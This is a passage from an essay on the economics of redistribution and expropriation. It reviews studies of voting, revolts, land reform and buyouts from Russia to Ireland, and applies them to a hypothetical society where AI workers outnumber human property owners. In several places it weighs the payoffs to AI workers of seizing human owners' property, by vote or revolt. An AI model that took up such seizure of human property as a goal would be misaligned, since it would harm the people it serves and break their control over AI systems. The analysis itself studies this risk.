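Economists have tested predictions of both the voting model and the revolt model on real countries. If the voting model is right, democracies with more unequal incomes should redistribute more, and taxes on the rich should rise when poor people get the vote. If the revolt model is right, rulers should extend the vote when they have reason to fear a revolution. The data support parts of both models, but voters with low and middle incomes have taken much less from the rich than the simple voting model predicts.

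### Do more unequal democracies redistribute more?

Perotti (1996), in *Growth, Income Distribution, and Democracy*, looked for a link between inequality and redistribution in 49 countries. He measured equality by the share of income going to the middle class, defined as people between the 40th and 80th percentiles, in surveys from around 1960. The model predicts lower tax rates where this share is larger, because the voter in the middle has less to gain from redistribution. After allowing for national income and the share of people over 65, Perotti found almost no relationship with marginal tax rates between 1970 and 1985. In the 27 democracies, an extra percentage point of income for the middle class went with a tax rate almost two points lower, as predicted, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Of the five other measures of taxing and spending he tested, only spending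 on social security and welfare clearly fit the model. The share of people over 65 predicted tax rates much better than the distribution of income did.

The surveys behind these results differed in whom they covered and what they counted as income. Most of the democracies were also rich, so Perotti could not separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth. He found that countries with higher tax rates grew faster, which he thought hardly any standard theory could explain, but he warned that his method for separating cause from effect might not work well here. If taxes do as little harm as his estimate implies, fear of damaging the economy is a poor explanation for voters' restraint.

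Milanovic (2000), in *The median-voter hypothesis, income inequality, and income redistribution*, argued that Perotti and others had tested the model with the wrong data. People decide how to vote based on their market income, meaning their income before taxes and benefits, but most surveys recorded income afterwards. A high tax also redistributes nothing if the people who pay it get the same money back. Milanovic used 79 household surveys taken between 1967 and 1997 in 24 countries, nearly all of them democracies. He ranked people by market income and calculated how much taxes and cash benefits added to the poorer half's share of all income.

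Redistribution raised the poorer half's share of income by about 12 percentage points on average, and by more in more unequal countries. For each point less of market income the poorer half started with, it gained about one point more from redistribution, so its final share was about the same as elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that inequality leads to redistribution.

Pensions account for much of this. Retired people who live on a state pension have almost no market income, so they look extremely poor before the pension is counted. When Milanovic counted pensions as market income, the average gain fell to 6 points, and a country where the poorer half's share started one point lower made up only 0.7 of that point. The calculation also has a built-in bias. The gain is the poorer half's final share minus its market share, so any error that makes people look poorer before tax makes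 the state look more generous.

Countries with similar market inequality can also redistribute very different amounts. In the 1990s, the Gini index of market incomes, on a scale of 0 to 100, was between 50 and 53 in both Sweden and the United States. After taxes and benefits, it was about 26 in Sweden and about 42 in the United States.

In the voting model, a median voter with 80 percent of the mean income would choose a flat tax of 20 percent and come out 2.5 percent ahead, under the damage assumed for the society of 100. But Milanovic found that people just below the middle of the income ranking paid more in direct taxes than they received in cash benefits, losing an average of 3.6 percent of their disposable income. People just above the middle lost almost 10 percent. Public services quite possibly made up for these losses, because direct taxes were 1.6 times as large as cash benefits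 and helped to pay for schools and health care, which the surveys didn't record.

Milanovic then tried a weaker test, asking whether the middle class lost less in countries where it started poorer. It did, but he concluded that the pattern nearly disappeared once he left out pensions. That conclusion may be too strong, because the estimated effect fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 of a point for each point of income the middle class lacked, although it was less precise and explained very little of the variation between countries. He suggested that middle-income voters may support benefits for the poor as insurance against becoming poor themselves, or that elected politicians may not follow the median voter very closely.

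Tests within one country have given the median voter model no more support. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* compared American states between 1979 and 1991 and found little sign that state governments redistributed more where inequality was higher.

Greater inequality does not always make the median voter poorer relative to the mean, which could explain some of the weak results in real countries. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with three groups of equal size. If their incomes are 2, 3 and 7, the mean is 4 and the median voter has 3, so that voter wants a tax of 25 percent under the same assumption about damage. If the incomes are 0, 4 and 8, inequality is greater but the median equals the mean, and the median voter wants no tax. This exception would not protect a human rentier in the society of 100, because nearly all the voters there have the same income,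 which is about half the mean.

### What changes when a country becomes democratic

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because democracies differ from dictatorships in many lasting ways. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared each country with itself before and after a change of regime. They classified 184 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960 to 2010, left out the Soviet Union and its satellites, and controlled for each country's earlier tax level and income. Their main sample for taxes contains 92 moves into or out of democracy.

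Democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16 percent in the long run, or roughly 2.4 percentage points. The full increase took about 15 years.

The simplest voting model predicts a far larger change. In that model, a country whose median voter has 80 percent of the mean income would go from no redistributive tax when the rich rule to a 20 percent tax under majority rule. Real dictatorships already collect taxes, and some redistribute to stay in power, so the actual increase should be smaller than the model predicts. But 2.4 percent of national income is still a modest increase for a reform that gives poor people the vote.

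The effect on inequality was less certain. In one estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues, the Gini index after taxes fell by about 2 points within five years, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1. So democracy may reduce inequality moderately, or not at all. The inequality data are also poorer than the tax data. They don't claim to have isolated the effect of democratisation, since something else that happened at the same time could have changed taxes.

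Taxes might rise without making incomes more equal for several reasons. The old elite may keep its influence, for instance by controlling parties and local police. Consistent with this, inequality tended to rise after democratisation in countries where a few people owned most of the land. Democracy can also open up careers that the old regime reserved for a few. After apartheid ended, inequality in South Africa increased, probably in part because some black South Africans could now earn much more than others.

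Another possibility is that the middle class takes most of the money. The economist George Stigler called this "Director's Law", after his colleague Aaron Director, who thought that democracies tax both the rich and the poor for the benefit of people in between. This pattern would protect human owners only if AI incomes varied enough for there to be a middle class. If AI workers all earned the same subsistence wage, the voter in the middle would be as poor as the other workers.

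### War and taxes on the rich

Total tax revenue is a poor guide to who pays. Aidt and Jensen, in a study surveyed by Acemoglu and colleagues, report that direct taxes, such as income tax, fell and indirect taxes on goods rose as Western countries extended the vote between 1860 and 1938. New voters got a larger state, but they seem to have paid for much of it themselves.

In *Taxing the Rich*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that mass warfare, not suffrage, produced the high top tax rates of the twentieth century. The New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* reports that in 1900 the average top income tax rate was lower in advanced economies where all men could vote than in those where they couldn't. An earlier study by Scheve and Stasavage followed 13 rich countries from 1916 to 2000 and found that universal suffrage had no effect on the income share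 of the top 1 percent.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that people supported taxing the rich as compensation for an unfair sacrifice. Governments sent poor men to fight while the owners of capital stayed at home, and a heavy tax on the owners made the burden more equal. They expect taxes on the rich to rise in peacetime only if somebody finds a similar argument that doesn't depend on war.

Juliana Londoño Vélez, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), compared top income tax rates in a large group of rich countries and also attributed higher rates to wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served, rather than to democracy. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase.

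Much of this evidence comes from the two world wars. Several countries extended the vote during or soon after the first, so the effects of war and suffrage are hard to separate. Acemoglu and colleagues also object that Scheve and Stasavage's work on top incomes holds education constant, which would hide any equalizing effect democracy has through expanding schools. Acemoglu and colleagues find no effect of foreign wars since 1960 on total tax revenue in their own data, but few countries in that period fought on the scale of the world wars.

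If compensation persuades voters, who bears the risks may matter more to human owners than the human share of income. In a war between two states with AI armies, AI workers could say that they were being destroyed to defend property they didn't own. The same argument might work without a war, for example if owners routinely deleted obsolete workers. It would be directed at humans as a group, and so would favour a tax targeted at them over a general one.

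### When the electorate changed for an outside reason

A better test of the voting model is to study a place where the electorate changed while other things stayed much the same. *The Effect of the Expansion of the Voting Franchise* (Husted and Kenny, 1997) used data on 46 US states from 1950 to 1988 to study the end of poll taxes and literacy tests. Poll taxes made people pay to vote, and both restrictions kept poor people from voting, especially black people in the South. After the restrictions ended, turnout rose, particularly among the poor, and welfare spending rose sharply. Other kinds of state spending did not increase significantly.

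Most of the restrictions ended in the 1960s, when the civil rights movement and new federal programmes were also changing welfare in the South. Acemoglu and colleagues report that Besley, Persson and Sturm found the same reforms made elections more competitive and reduced state taxes relative to income. Poor voters may therefore have gained a larger share of the budget without the budget as a whole growing.

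Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Abrams and Settle (1999) estimated that their enfranchisement raised social welfare spending by 28 percent. But because the study covers only one country, the effect of women's votes would be hard to separate from that of any other change in the early 1970s that affected welfare spending.

The cleanest evidence comes from Brazil's switch from paper ballots to electronic voting machines, which Fujiwara (2015) studies in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*. Until the mid-1990s, voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, though 23 percent of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. In São Paulo in 1998, voters had to choose from 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Many people handed in blank or invalid ballots, which officials discarded. The machines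 had a keypad like a telephone's, showed a photograph of the chosen candidate and warned voters who typed a number that didn't exist. The government introduced them mainly to count votes faster and more cheaply.

Brazil didn't have enough electronic voting machines for every municipality in 1998, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Towns just above and just below that cutoff are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the machines. Fujiwara found that the machines reduced wasted votes by more than 10 percent of turnout. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate, and left-wing parties gained.

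Fujiwara compared states to find out what the new voters got. If 80 percent of the voters in one state live in large municipalities and 30 percent in another, the first state gets most of its new voters in 1998 and the second in 2002, when every municipality used the machines. If these voters cause health spending to rise, it should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. Spending followed this pattern. Effectively giving the vote to about a tenth of the electorate raised state health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Mothers with little education made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while better-educated mothers saw no such change.

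This part of the study rests on only 27 states, and an unrelated change could in principle have followed the same timetable. It also covers only how states spent money and does not measure whether they took more from the rich. Still, it suggests that small changes in who can vote may matter more than large differences in inequality, which have often failed to predict taxes.

Owners can lose wealth as soon as the electorate changes, before the government takes anything. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Baland and Robinson, which found that left-wing parties gained many votes and land prices fell after Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. Another study they cite found the reverse in the American South, where farm values rose when states took the vote away from black citizens after Reconstruction. It also found that the number of teachers per pupil in black schools fell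 by 10 to 23 percent.

### Do rulers share power because they fear revolt?

Researchers can't observe how much a ruler fears a revolution, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a substitute. They found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after upheaval nearby, and found little support for the theory that economic development was responsible. But a revolution abroad can spread ideas as well as fear. Acemoglu and colleagues criticise another study that uses the same measure because foreign revolutions may affect a country in more than one way.

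Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, examined a single reform, the Great Reform Act of 1832, in much more detail. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in England burned hayricks and smashed threshing machines in what became known as the Swing riots. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, the year before the Act passed. The existing voters were few and mostly well off, so this is close to what the revolt model describes, in which people who hold power agree to share it after seeing violence for themselves. However, the riots did not break out at random, and the same local grievances might have produced both riots and reformers.

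The labourers who rioted did not get the vote. Most of the new voters were middle-class, and in Britain's towns such voters often cut spending on public services because they paid the property taxes that funded them. In *Democratization and the Size of Government* (2013), Aidt and Jensen found a similar pattern across Western Europe between 1820 and 1913, with tax revenue per person first falling and then rising as countries extended the vote further. A closer test suggested that the vote might not have caused this. Human owners facing unrest among AI workers might likewise give the vote to AI investors and managers, who would pay taxes and might vote to keep them low.

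Inequality appears to make violence more likely. Perotti combined political assassinations, violent deaths and coups into an index of instability and found strong evidence that instability was higher in more unequal countries, though the same data had shown almost no link between inequality and tax rates. The index doesn't measure how often the poor rebel, however, because generals or wealthy families often stage coups. Acemoglu and colleagues' data also show a temporary rise in inequality shortly before countries became democratic. The revolt model predicts this, but an economic crisis could also explain it by both raising inequality and bringing down a dictator.

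Many countries have become democratic without much pressure from the poor. *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), by the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, examines the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. Conflict over distribution played a part in just over half of them. A substantial number of all the transitions occurred in very unequal countries, where both Boix's theory and the revolt model predict that the rich will resist. Fewer than a third of the returns to dictatorship resulted from conflict between elites and the masses. Haggard and Kaufman had to judge from historical accounts whether a conflict was about distribution, and other scholars might classify some cases differently. Their period also includes the collapse of communism, when there was no class of rich property owners to threaten. The revolt model seems to describe one common route to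 democracy, but elites have often given up power for other reasons.

### How far the scenario lies outside the data

No country in these samples has a rich group as small as the human minority in the scenario, or a majority as poor and uniform as the AI workers. The table compares the two imaginary societies with some of Milanovic's surveys, using his figures that count pensions as income. The last column shows how many percentage points taxes and benefits add to the poorer half's share of all income.

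| Society | Gini before taxes and benefits | Gain of the poorer half |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1986 | 31 | 0.4 |
| Denmark, 1987 | 38 | 12.4 |
| United States, 1997 | 48 | 4.1 |
| Ireland, 1987 | 53 | 11.8 |
| Society of 100, general tax | 49 | 10.5 |
| Society of 100, targeted tax | 49 | 25.3 |
| Society of a million, general tax | 1 | less than 0.01 |
| Society of a million, targeted tax | 1 | 0.5 |

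The society of 100 has a Gini index similar to that of the United States in 1997. But American incomes rise gradually from bottom to top, and many people near the middle own houses or pension funds that a property tax would reach. In the society of 100, 99 members own nothing. A general tax there would give the poorer half about as much as the more generous European governments did. A targeted tax would give it about twice as much as any government in Milanovic's sample did, so nobody can judge from these countries whether voters would choose to redistribute less than that.

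The society of a million is even further from anything on record. Its Gini is 1, while the lowest in the sample is 30. If Milanovic's equation held at a Gini that low, the poorer half would vote to give up about 11 points of its income share, which makes no sense. The one human there is also a much smaller group than any economists call rich. The top 1 percent of a country of 50 million is half a million people, who have relatives, employees and votes.

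These studies also cover taxes and benefits that apply to everyone by the same or nearly the same rules. Land seizures and nationalisations are closer to a tax that only humans pay, because the state took property from a particular group of owners.

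## When land and firms were seized: datasets and revolutionary cases

In Latin America, where a few families long owned much of the farmland, dictatorships seized about twice as much property as democracies did. If poor voters were the main danger to rich owners, democracies would have seized more.

In *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, Michael Albertus measured how much private land 19 countries expropriated each year from 1951 to 1990, as a share of their cultivable land. He excluded public land given to settlers, titles granted to people who already farmed a plot, and market sales, because none of these takes land from an unwilling owner. The expropriated land totaled about 140 million hectares, roughly the area of Spain, France and Germany combined. Autocracies expropriated an average of 1.9 percent of cultivable land per year, compared with 0.9 percent for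 democracies.

Expropriation often came in bursts. Nicaragua took 63 percent of its cultivable land in 1979, the year revolutionaries overthrew the Somoza family. Albertus estimated the chance that a government would start an extreme programme, one that took at least 3 percent of cultivable land in a year. Over five years, the chance was 6 percent for a democracy and 24 percent for an autocracy. If those rates held for forty years, the chance would be 39 percent for a democracy and 89 percent for an autocracy. The two largest democratic reforms, in Guatemala and Chile, ended in military coups, and the new regimes gave much of the land back.

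Dictatorships also differed more from one another, since some broke up the great estates and others protected them. Albertus thinks this uncertainty led many landowners to support democracy, and that voters demanded less from them to keep their support. His measure is crude, because it counts a hectare of irrigated valley the same as a hectare of dry pasture. It also doesn't show whether the owners were paid.

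Bagnall's doctoral thesis, *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World* (2025), covers 101 former colonies between 1945 and 2020 and sorts 123 land reforms into two groups. Market-oriented reforms protect private property and rely on voluntary or compensated transfers. State-oriented reforms take land without compensation and leave the state in control of it.

| Government that began the reform | Market-oriented | State-oriented |
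|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 31 | 2 |
| Mixed regime | 32 | 12 |
| Autocracy | 23 | 23 |

Democracies almost never chose confiscation, while autocracies chose it half the time, but democracy may not fully explain the difference. Left-wing governments and Soviet allies favoured state-oriented reform, and after the Cold War aid donors promoted the other kind, just as many more countries became democratic. The categories also don't record how much owners received, so a reform that paid a small part of the market value can count as compensated.

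### Rulers who own no land

The simplest voting and revolt models have only two groups, the rich and the poor. Albertus's *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) adds a third, the people who run the state, who may own no land and not need the landowners' support. It argues that such rulers gain from expropriating the landed elite. They get rid of rivals, show the group that brought them to power that they rely on no one else, and can give the land to poor people who might otherwise rebel.

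Peru is Albertus's main example. The generals who took power there in 1968 were not landowners' allies, and by 1980 the military government had carried out about 15,000 expropriations. Albertus studied each one in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution Under Autocracy*. In *Land, The First Frontier*, Saleh (2025) interviewed him about his later book, *Land Power*. Albertus described meeting one of the owners, who was by then in his seventies and working as an archivist for a state land agency. The man had a duffel bag at home full of official papers on the valuation and seizure of his own farm, for which he had never been compensated.

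Institutions can stop a land reform even when rulers and landowners are split. Albertus (2015), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, notes that a legislature can refuse to fund it, landowners can capture the bureaucracy, and judges can strike down the law. Dictators usually face the fewest of these obstacles. Among democracies, he expects more redistribution where fewer bodies can block a decision. This gives some support to giving humans a veto over changes to the property rules.

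Expropriation also seems to help dictators stay in power. Albertus (2011), in *Political regimes and redistribution*, found that dictators who expropriated tended to last longer, although a dictator who is already secure may find it easier to confront landowners. He also found that democracies redistribute more when the old elite was weak during the transition to democracy, as it is after a revolution. Some dictators use land reform to prevent such a transition, and according to *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022), reforms take a special form when this is their main purpose.

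Human rentiers might therefore have more to fear from a small group of AI officials or generals than from AI voters. Such rulers would need nothing from humans, and could use human property to reward the AIs that kept them in power. Rulers who owned land or shares themselves would have more reason not to seize property.

### Oil companies and high prices

A foreign oil company, like a human rentier, owns something valuable in a state it doesn't control. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin, covers nationalisations around the world between 1960 and 2002. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak, as measured both by limits on the executive and by the level of democracy. In a summary for VoxEU, they report that this also holds within a single country over time, so it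 doesn't just reflect lasting differences between countries.

They explain nationalisation as a commitment problem, like the one that can prevent a buyout. Suppose an oilfield earns 100 a year and the company pays 30 of that in tax. The state would run the field less well and earn only 70, which is still 40 more than the tax. If nationalisation would cost the state 50 a year in lost foreign investment, it leaves the company alone. If the oil price then doubles, the state could earn 140 from the field instead of 60 in tax. The gain is now 80, so if the cost is still 50, the state is better off nationalising.

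The company would rather pay 90 in tax than lose the field, and the government would be no worse off. But the company can't commit to paying that tax, and the government can't commit to leaving the field alone, so the government nationalises the field even though this is wasteful.

As AI workers multiplied, rents on human-owned land and energy might rise in the same way, while seizing that property stayed as difficult as before. Albertus told Saleh that population growth is one of the main forces behind large changes in land ownership, and an AI population could grow far faster than a human one. Human owners might be safer with a tax that rose automatically with their rents, if a machine or an outside body could collect it without their cooperation.

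### Confiscation in Russia

Russia's monarchy began seizing farmland before the revolution. *The Bolshevik Czar* quotes the historian Stephen Kotkin's estimate that the tsarist government confiscated at least 15 million acres (6 million hectares) during the First World War. The owners, who included ethnic Germans, received little or nothing. The government planned to give the Germans' land to brave soldiers and landless peasants, and this encouraged peasants to expect much more. Kotkin thinks the seizures contributed to the grain shortage of 1916 and the bread riots of 1917, because they took land from some of the country's most productive farmers.

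After the tsar abdicated in March 1917, the Provisional Government put off a decision about land, and peasants began taking over estates that spring. More than 80 percent of the population lived in the countryside. As Jacobin's *The 1917 Peasant Revolutions* (2017) points out, peasants also filled the army, and armed peasants could keep a government in power or bring it down. The landlords had no other force to protect them.

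The Bolsheviks had few followers in the countryside and would have preferred the state to take the land, according to *The Peasant Revolution*, an essay in the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. But when they seized power in November, Lenin told the congress of soviets that settling the land question could "pacify and satisfy the vast masses of poor peasants". The Second All-Russian Congress of Soviets' *Decree on the Land* (1917) abolished landlords' property "without any compensation", which legalized the peasants' seizures and set off more. The *Peasant Mandate* (1917), which Lenin included in the decree, promised former owners only temporary public support.

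In 1905, private owners held about 110 million hectares in European Russia, more than a third of the farmland. Some were peasants, but around 28,000 large owners held more than half of this private land. Russian nobles disposed of roughly half their land between the end of serfdom in 1861 and the First World War, often by selling it to peasants. Nobles who put the money into a Russian bank or government bonds could still lose it, because the Bolsheviks nationalised the banks in December 1917 and cancelled the state's debts early the next year. Selling protected only those who had moved the money abroad.

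*Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) estimates that the First World War, the civil war and the famine that followed caused 13 million more deaths than Russia would have had in peacetime. Only one in eight of these deaths occurred on First World War battlefields. Hunger and the diseases that came with it killed more people than the fighting did. The estimates don't separately count landowners whom peasants or soldiers killed for their property.

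### What wrecked the Russian economy?

Assadi cites the Russian collapse as a warning. National income fell by almost a fifth between 1913 and 1917, and by 1921 it was more than three-fifths below its 1913 level. But confiscation coincided with a civil war and the forced collection of grain, and each could have caused much of the decline.

For factories, the timing suggests that confiscation contributed heavily to the decline. Markevich and Harrison found that half of the fall in large-scale industry took place in 1918, before the heaviest fighting between the Red and White armies. The decline was also concentrated in the sectors the state nationalised. They conclude that War Communism, the Bolsheviks' system of confiscation and rule by decree, caused more disruption than the fighting.

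It is hard to tell how much of Russia's economic loss the seizures caused. The statistics for 1918 are the least reliable of the period. Russia also left the First World War that year, so arms factories lost their main customer, and the state took over some firms after their owners had already closed or abandoned them. Comparisons with other civil wars are also inconclusive. Spain lost more than a quarter of its output between 1935 and 1938, about half of Russia's loss, but production in the Confederate states also fell by half during the American Civil War.

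Peasants had taken most of the estates by 1918, yet farm output fell less than industrial output. In many places the peasants had already been renting the land and working it with their own tools, so they stopped paying rent and the change of owner made little difference to the harvest. More was lost on estates that landlords had managed themselves, because these were often well farmed and the peasants divided up the machinery and livestock.

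The state then began taking whatever grain the peasants grew beyond their own needs, so they had no reason to grow more. The harvest failed in 1921 for the third year running, and a catastrophic famine followed. Markevich and Harrison say nobody has separated the effect of these confiscations from those of war and bad weather. But taking the new farmers' crops seems to have done more damage than taking the old landlords' land.

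The recovery supports the same conclusion, because it happened even though the landlords got nothing back and the state kept the large factories. In March 1921 the government announced the New Economic Policy, which let peasants sell food and allowed small private businesses. Growth began the following year, and by 1928 national income was almost 10 percent above its 1913 level, although income per person was still about 3 percent below it. But much of the growth came from putting idle machines and workers back to use, and Markevich and Harrison don't think the policy could have supported long-term development.

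Taking property from people who only collect rent may therefore do less damage than Assadi suggests, if the people who do the work can trust the new rules. This is bad news for human rentiers, who would be much more like absentee landlords than factory managers.

Even a collapse like Russia's might not deter a revolt. If income halves for four years and then recovers in equal steps over the next seven, the loss is equivalent, at an interest rate of 5 percent, to a permanent cut in income of about 14 percent, not counting the growth that would otherwise have occurred. In the society of 100, each worker would still gain the equivalent of 0.71 a year from a revolt with that result.

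The workers would still have to get through the four bad years. With output halved and the human's share divided among them, each would have exactly 1, just enough to keep running. In the society of a million, each would have about 0.5 and couldn't keep running. Unlike starving Russians, though, software might be able to shut down and restart once the economy had recovered.

### Land reform in China

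China's Communists started taking land from landlords in 1946, during their civil war with the Nationalists, and extended the reform to nearly all of China after winning in 1949. The party had military control everywhere by then, but it wanted the peasants to take part, so it sent teams into the villages to organise meetings where poor peasants accused their landlords in public.

Landlords received no payment for the land, animals and tools they lost. A 1950 law let them keep a share of land equal to everyone else's if they farmed it themselves, but many died before they could. *Socialism in the Countryside*, a passage from a history textbook, puts the number of landlords killed at 1 to 2 million. About 300 million peasants received some 47 million hectares, more than 40 percent of the farmland.

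Grain output still rose, according to official figures, from 113 million tonnes in 1949 to 164 million in 1952, above the best years before the war with Japan. Peace explains much of the increase, and the officials who compiled the figures had reasons to exaggerate. But as in Russia, the farmers who did the work were still there, and now they kept more of what they grew.

The same government had paid landlords nothing, but it partly compensated factory owners. When it took over private industry and commerce in 1956, it promised the owners 5 percent a year on the official value of their businesses, and it paid until 1966. At an interest rate of 5 percent, ten such payments are worth 39 percent of that value. The official valuations were often low, so the true compensation rate was lower still. The party wanted the factory owners' technical and commercial skills, which may explain why it treated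 them better than the landlords, and many of them stayed on as managers.

### Broken promises in Cuba

Fidel Castro's Rebel Army took control of Cuba in January 1959, after the old army collapsed. The new government's first land reform, in May, limited most holdings to about 400 hectares, with a higher limit for very productive estates. Unlike the Russian and Chinese governments, Castro's promised to pay for the land. It offered owners 20-year bonds with interest of up to 4.5 percent, but valued the land at what they had declared for tax, which was far below market prices. Few owners ever received the bonds.

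The United States demanded prompt payment in full, relations broke down, and in July 1960 Cuba passed a law to nationalise American property. The law offered owners 30-year bonds at 2 percent interest, worth about 54 percent of their face value when discounted at 5 percent. But Cuba would pay only from a fund that depended on large American purchases of Cuban sugar, which the United States had just cut. The US government later certified nearly 6,000 claims, worth about $1.9 billion. Cuba did agree to pay lump sums to owners from several countries it still traded with, including France, Switzerland and Canada. The hope of future trade seems to have led to this compensation, which the law alone had not produced.

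Albertus calculates that Cuba expropriated 73 percent of its land area, a larger share than any other country in his data. Around 100,000 tenants and squatters received plots, but the government kept most of the large estates whole and ran them itself. The new rulers executed several hundred of the old regime's officials and soldiers, but there was no mass killing of landowners like China's. Many owners left for Florida.

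Cuba's sugar harvest fell from 6.8 million tonnes in 1961 to 3.8 million in 1963. Experienced managers had left, but the government had also ploughed up cane fields to plant other crops, there was a drought, and the American embargo cut off spare parts. The record therefore can't show how much damage the seizures did by themselves.

### Did seizure spread to other owners?

In Russia, seizures spread quickly. In 1917, villagers also took land from "separators", neighbours who had left the village commune to farm on their own. In 1918, the state took the peasants' grain. After a pause in the 1920s, it forced the peasants onto collective farms from 1929 and took control of the land they had won in the revolution. Markevich and Harrison attribute 5.5 to 6.5 million premature deaths to the famine that followed.

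The pause was shorter in China, where most peasants had received their plots by 1952 and by the end of 1956 nearly all belonged to cooperatives that controlled the land. The Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. The government returned to family farming only in the late 1970s and 1980s, when it gave households long-term rights to use particular fields, and output rose.

Cuba seized large estates first, then foreign companies, then large Cuban firms. In 1963 it took most farms of more than 67 hectares, and in 1968 tens of thousands of small shops and workshops. But most small farmers kept their land.

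Assadi's argument depends on people recognising that a seizure could spread to their own property. Russian peasants had clear warning of this in *Socializing the Land* (1918), the law that put the land decree into practice. It abolished all property in land, stopped peasants from selling, renting out or bequeathing their plots, and favoured collective farming. Peasants supported the seizures anyway, perhaps because they trusted that the seizures would stop at landlords and spare people who worked the land, or because they thought a few good years were worth the risk.

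In the society of 100, a worker that doubled its income for twelve years by taking the human's property and then lost everything would average the equivalent of 0.89 a year at an interest rate of 5 percent. It would get 1 a year by leaving the human alone. At 45 percent interest, taking the property would be worth 1.98 a year, so an impatient worker would do it.

People who receive seized land don't always lose it later. After Bolivia's revolution of 1952, peasants received land from the great estates and mostly kept it. Russia, China and Cuba differed in that a party opposed to private ownership had sole control of the armed forces. Governments can also keep farmers dependent without taking the land back. Albertus told Saleh that governments often give new farmers weak property rights to keep them vulnerable, and he cites Mexico's long-ruling party as one that used land reform to make farmers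 rely on the state.

AI workers considering a seizure would therefore need to know who would control the property afterwards. They might run little risk of losing it later if each worker got its own share and could defend it in court, but if the state took the property on their behalf, they would depend on whoever ran the state.

### Threats that ended quietly

Revolutions are easy to find in the historical record, but many threats to property end with a lower rent, a higher wage or a new tax, and leave few traces. Suppose owners in 100 countries face a serious threat. In 70 they make concessions, in 20 they crush the movement, and in 10 they lose everything in a revolution. Someone who studied only those 10 would find confiscation every time, although the actual risk was 10 percent.

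*Measuring Land Reform* (2015), another chapter of Albertus's book, makes the related criticism that many earlier studies looked only at countries with major land reforms, so they couldn't explain why reform happened there and not elsewhere. Albertus's own data include years in which governments took nothing, about half of the total. Bagnall also includes 18 countries that had no land reform. Bagnall suggests that some elites avoided reform to preserve authoritarian rule, but autocracies make up 44 percent of these countries and 46 percent of the countries that had reform, so the absence of reform is little evidence of what kind of government a country had.

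Neither dataset records concessions that may have prevented a seizure. The Cuban revolution, for example, led President Kennedy to start the Alliance for Progress in 1961, which offered Latin American governments money partly to reform their tax and land systems. Some of those reforms appear in Albertus's data as expropriations, but a tax increase that reduced rural unrest would not appear.

Russia's tsar also tried concessions after peasant uprisings in 1905. He cancelled the payments that former serfs still owed for their land, starting from January 1907, while his troops put down the revolt. The landlords kept their estates for another ten years. Historians know this case well because a revolution followed it, which may make such concessions look less effective than they usually are.

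## When landlords were bought out: Ireland, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Between the 1880s and the 1950s, landlords in Ireland, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea lost most of the farmland they rented out. In each case the government promised to pay for the land it took or helped tenants to buy it. Most of the tenants had little or no savings, like AI workers on a subsistence wage. Some Irish landlords received more than anyone else would have paid for their estates, while many Japanese landlords ended up with a few percent of what their land had been worth. The prices set by law explain only part of this gap. Much also depended on when the state paid, what unit it counted the payments in, and where the money came from.

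### Ireland: cash from the British Treasury

After bad harvests in the late 1870s, many Irish tenants faced eviction. Michael Davitt's Land League organised protests, which turned into agrarian violence across the west of Ireland, according to Ask About Ireland. The conflict became known as the Land War.

The British government responded with the Land Act of 1881, which left the landlords in possession but reduced their income. Tenants could ask a court to fix a fair rent for fifteen years, and landlords couldn't evict those who paid it. The courts cut rents by about a fifth on average, and by about a fifth again when the first terms ran out. Under an act of 1885, tenants could buy their farms with a state loan for the whole price, repaying 4 percent of the loan a year for 49 years.

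Sales sped up under the Wyndham Act of 1903. Landlords could still refuse to sell, but the terms were attractive. Under some earlier acts, the state had paid sellers in government stock, whose price could fall. Now it paid cash and added a 12 percent bonus, as *The sale of the Leinster estate* (2013) explains. Tenants had about 68½ years to repay their loans.

The average price was 22 times the yearly rent, according to *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*, so a farm rented at £20 a year would sell for £440. The tenant borrowed this sum and paid an annuity of 3.25 percent, or £14.30 a year, which covered 2.75 percent interest and a small repayment of the debt. This was 28 percent less than the rent, and the family would eventually own the farm. The landlord received the £440 and a bonus of about £53. Invested at 4 percent, this £493 would bring in £19.70 a year, almost as much as the rent,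 and the landlord would have no arrears to collect.

Landlords and tenants could both gain because the British state could borrow at low interest. Land priced at 22 times its annual rent returned about 4.5 percent a year, and tenants might stop paying. Lenders trusted the Treasury much more, so they accepted a lower rate, and the Treasury passed the saving on to the tenants. Taxpayers funded the bonus.

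In March 1903, a newspaper report headed *Irish Land Bill* described a plan to lend £100 million over about fifteen years and give £12 million to encourage sales. By 1914, tenants had bought 9.2 million acres for just over £82 million, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *The Irish land question*, which concludes that the landlords were overpaid. Foley-Fisher and McLaughlin's *Capitalising on the Irish land question* reports that, over the whole period of reform, the state advanced more than £127 million and over three-quarters of the island's land changed hands.

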